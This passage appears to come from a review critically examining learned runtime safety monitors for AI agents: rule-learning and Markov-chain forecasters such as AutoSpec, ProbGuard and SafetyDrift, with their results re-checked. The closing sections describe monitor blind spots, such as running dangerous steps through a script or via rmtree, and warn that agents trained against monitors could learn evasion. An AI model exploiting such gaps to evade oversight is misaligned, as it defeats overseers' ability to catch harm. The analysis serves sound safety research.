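| Random edits | 0.69 | 1 / 32 | 0.49 | 35 / 0 |
| Edits without logic programming | 0.48 | 26 / 0 | 0.67 | 26 / 0 |
| Language model shown ten labelled sessions | 0.81 | 12 / 0 | 0.88 | 4 / 9 |
| AutoSpec | 0.98 | 0 / 2 | 0.93 | 3 / 4 |

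Ma and colleagues describe these as results on held-out sessions, but their numbers don't fit that description. In the household test, the experts' rules missed 35 unsafe sessions and had a recall of 32.7%, which implies that the test included 52 unsafe sessions. The whole data set contains only 52, so holding them out would have left none to learn from. AutoSpec's two F1 scores also match those it reached on the sessions used to refine its rules.

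The code results are also inconsistent, because the other methods' figures imply 38 unsafe test sessions, while AutoSpec's precision of 96.0% with two false alarms implies 48. The figures of 0.98 and 0.93 therefore probably measure how well the rules fit the sessions that AutoSpec used to choose them.

The benefit of logic programming is clearer on the sessions used for refinement. Starting from the same household rules, AutoSpec reached an F1 score of 0.93 with logic programming and 0.76 without it. For code, where both versions started from a rule that never raised an alarm, AutoSpec scored 0.98 with logic programming and 0.20 without it. This guidance evidently helps AutoSpec find rules that fit these sessions, but it adds 8 to 16 seconds.

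A separate experiment did test the rules on new sessions. The researchers learned the rules from a random 70% of the sessions and tested them on the other 30%. F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for household tasks. The household test had only 30 sessions. Its precision of 80% and recall of 88.9% most likely mean the rules caught 16 of 18 unsafe sessions and flagged 4 of 12 normal ones.

The test sessions, which Ma and colleagues call "incoming tasks", came from a random split, so they were unlikely to include a new kind of task. The code data had at most four unsafe sessions for each kind of risk. For a kind with four, the chance that all of them were in the test set was about 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. A stricter test would have withheld every session of one kind from training, as Kus and colleagues did with attacks on the gas pipeline.

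Ten practitioners judged that AutoSpec's rules would be easier to modify than a language model's verdicts, rating the rules 4.83 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.73 for the language model.

### The chance of staying safe

AutoSpec's rules raise an alarm when an action matches a known danger. *ProbGuard*, released in 2025 and presented at a software engineering conference in October 2026, tries to warn earlier by estimating whether a session is heading toward danger. One of its examples is a household robot that is allowed to leave the stove on and unattended for up to 10 minutes.

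Experts first choose the predicates, which are yes-or-no questions: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The answers at any moment form a state. The software counts how often each state followed another in recorded sessions. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one.

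A made-up chain with three states shows the calculation:

- **Away:** the stove is on and the robot has left the kitchen.
- **Finished:** the stove is off and the session is over.
- **Unsafe:** the robot has been away too long with the stove on.

Suppose the records contain ten transitions from "away". In five the robot stayed away, in four it finished safely and in one it became unsafe. If *p* is the chance of never becoming unsafe, starting from "away", then

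p = 0.5 × p + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0

so *p* is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. *ProbGuard* intervenes when *p* is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 it would step in as soon as the robot left the kitchen, and with a threshold of 0.7 it would not.

If the counts for the ten transitions had been 6, 4 and 0, simple counting would make *p* equal to 1, as if an accident were impossible. To avoid this, the software adds 1 to the count of every transition that experts consider possible. The counts become 7, 5 and 1, and *p* falls to 5/6, or 0.83. With original counts of 60, 40 and 0, *p* would be 41/42, or 0.98, because one added count matters less when there are more data. Transitions that experts have ruled out, such as a crashed car reaching its destination, keep a probability of zero.

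### What the guarantee requires

The PAC analysis in *ProbGuard* gives the number of sessions needed for the estimated probability to be close to the true one with high confidence. The analysis assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states. This assumption fails if, for example, a robot that has forgotten the stove once is more likely to forget it again and no predicate records the first lapse. Like the flight-test guarantees, the analysis also requires future sessions to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. By default, however, the software samples tasks uniformly, which may not match what users ask for.

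The household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 sessions to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The driving models are harder to certify because the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. The forecast therefore depends on very rare transitions, and a tiny error in the probability of one can cause a large error in the forecast. For example, if a car has a 0.0001 probability per step of leaving a state safely and the same probability of leaving it unsafely, its chance of staying safe is 50%. If the probability of leaving unsafely is really 0.0003, the chance of staying safe is 25%.

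Without the added counts, 185 to 1,016 driving runs would be enough for a weaker guarantee, but the analysis would have to treat transitions that never occurred as impossible. The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of the results below.

### Warning times on the road

The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten logic and contains no language model. They covered seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. The researchers measured false alarms separately, on safe runs.

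| Threshold | Shortest average warning | Median | Longest | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold that also flagged every safe run, so it is not evidence that the monitor can predict unsafe behaviour. The results at a threshold of 0.3 are more useful, although three of the seven warnings were shorter than a second. The shortest was 0.01 seconds, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its calculation.

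An earlier system, REDriver, warned further in advance than ProbGuard in three of the seven scenarios at its most sensitive setting. *ProbGuard* doesn't report REDriver's false alarm rate, so the comparison can't show which system is better.

### Stopping a household robot or asking it to reconsider

In the household tests, GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model by current standards, controlled a simulated robot. When the monitor intervened, it either ended the session or added a warning to the model's prompt. The warning included the rule at risk of being broken, the current state and the transition that had triggered the intervention.

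| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe sessions | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| End the session | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| End the session | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| End the session | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| End the session | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original completion rate. Both results were better than those from ending the session at a threshold of 0.5. If no session counts as both unsafe and completed, about 38% of sessions with warnings were neither unsafe nor completed. Much of the improvement would then have come from robots that did no harm but also failed to finish.

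Ending the session at a threshold of 0.9 cut unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the robot completed only about one task in ten. The researchers learned a separate chain for each task from 30 runs of that task, so the results apply to new runs of the same tasks.

### Data leaks that the task category already predicts

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies Markov chains to office and programming tasks. Each state combines the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Hand-written rules assign each state one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

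Their chain has no state for a finished task, so it predicts that every agent will eventually commit a violation. They therefore calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps, using a separate chain for each of four task categories. They learned the chains from 285 sessions and tested them on 72. The monitor caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps early, with a false alarm rate of 11.8%. A language model that judged each step on its own caught 52.6%, with a false alarm rate of 38.2%.

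A much simpler monitor, which flagged every communication and data-handling session at the start, would have done about as well. Across all 357 sessions, violations occurred in every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks, but in only 3–4% of programming and system administration tasks. The simpler monitor would have caught 180 of the 186 sessions with violations (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 without (12%), so the test is weak evidence that the Markov chain adds anything beyond the task category.

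The labels may also be wrong, because the software doesn't read the emails. An agent that removes all the private data before sending a summary can still count as having leaked it.

### Other rules learned from agents' sessions

Several other methods from 2026 learn from whether the agent succeeded, which is easier to record than whether it was safe. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 180 sessions of a coding agent to learn readable rules about events such as repeated actions and tool errors. At each step, the monitor multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by about 1.065 if any rule is true and by 0.77 if none is. It stops the agent when the score reaches 100, which takes at least 73 steps even if a rule is true at every one. Some of the rules count events early in a session, so those events can keep raising the score long afterwards.

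On 120 other sessions, this monitor stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. The learned rules reduced the text the model processed by about a third, but catching only 30% of failures would be poor for a safety monitor. The method's statistical guarantee holds only if future sessions resemble the recorded ones.

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) derives seven rules from 92 sessions. It considers any feature whose correlation with success or failure is stronger than 0.1 in either direction. With so few sessions, a feature unrelated to the outcome has roughly a one-in-three chance of meeting that threshold.

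*AgentGuardian* (2026) learns from normal sessions alone. It lets one tool follow another only if that happened in at least one of those sessions, so a harmless new order of tools sets off an alarm. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learns a state machine from recorded runs and uses it to flag coding sessions that are likely to fail. The paper argues that learning without constructed counterexamples is feasible, despite Gold's theorem, because agents have few kinds of action, between 6 and 42 in its data. That makes the search easier, but Gold's theorem still applies, since an agent can repeat even a single action any number of times.

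A language model can also write the rules. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent receives rewards and a yes-or-no danger warning. After each round, it looks for the actions that tended to precede warnings and rewrites its own safety instructions.

### When the underlying model changes

Companies often replace the language model inside an agent. Ma and colleagues give this as a reason for updating rules automatically, but neither they nor *ProbGuard* tested rules learned from one model on another.

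A Markov chain is probably more vulnerable to a change in the agent's underlying model than AutoSpec's rules are. The chain describes how one particular agent behaves, whereas deleting a user's login keys is dangerous whichever model does it. Suppose a new model makes the robot stay away from the kitchen longer, so that of ten transitions from "away", seven stay there, two finish safely and one becomes unsafe. The chance of staying safe is now 0.67, but the old chain still gives 0.8, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 doesn't raise an alarm.

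Dhodapkar and Pishori come closest to a test. They ran 19 sessions with a second model from the same company and found similar violation rates in each category. They didn't measure how well the monitor worked on those sessions, and 19 is too few to show that the two models behave alike.

### Hazards without a predicate

As with the runway rules, AutoSpec cannot edit its rules to separate an unsafe session from a normal one if the predicates have the same values in both. Ma and colleagues suggest using the mistakes that remain after the last round to decide which predicates to add, but this works only for hazards that somebody has already seen and labelled. *ProbGuard* has the same weakness, and acknowledges that its PAC analysis doesn't cover a poor choice of predicates. Neither study tested a hazard that its predicates couldn't describe.

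*VIGIL* (2026), which enforces rules translated from written specifications, missed violations when an agent ran a script containing the dangerous steps, because the trace recorded that the script had run but not what it did. A new predicate wouldn't help unless the system also recorded more of what the script did.

### Agents trained against the rule

A developer might use a learned rule in training, penalising the agent each time it sets off an alarm. The agent could learn to stop deleting important files, or it could learn to delete them in a way the predicates don't recognise. The `rmtree` gap in AutoSpec's example arose by accident, but training would reward an agent for finding similar gaps.

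None of these studies trained an agent against its monitor. Ma and colleagues propose adding sessions from deliberate attacks to the labelled data so that AutoSpec can repair the gaps those attacks expose, but they haven't tried this. The warnings in *ProbGuard* changed only the prompt, so the model couldn't learn from one session how to avoid an alarm in the next. To test whether a rule still works after an agent has been trained against it, researchers would need people to label the agent's sessions without seeing the alarms. Without those labels, researchers couldn't tell whether fewer alarms meant safer behaviour or better evasion.
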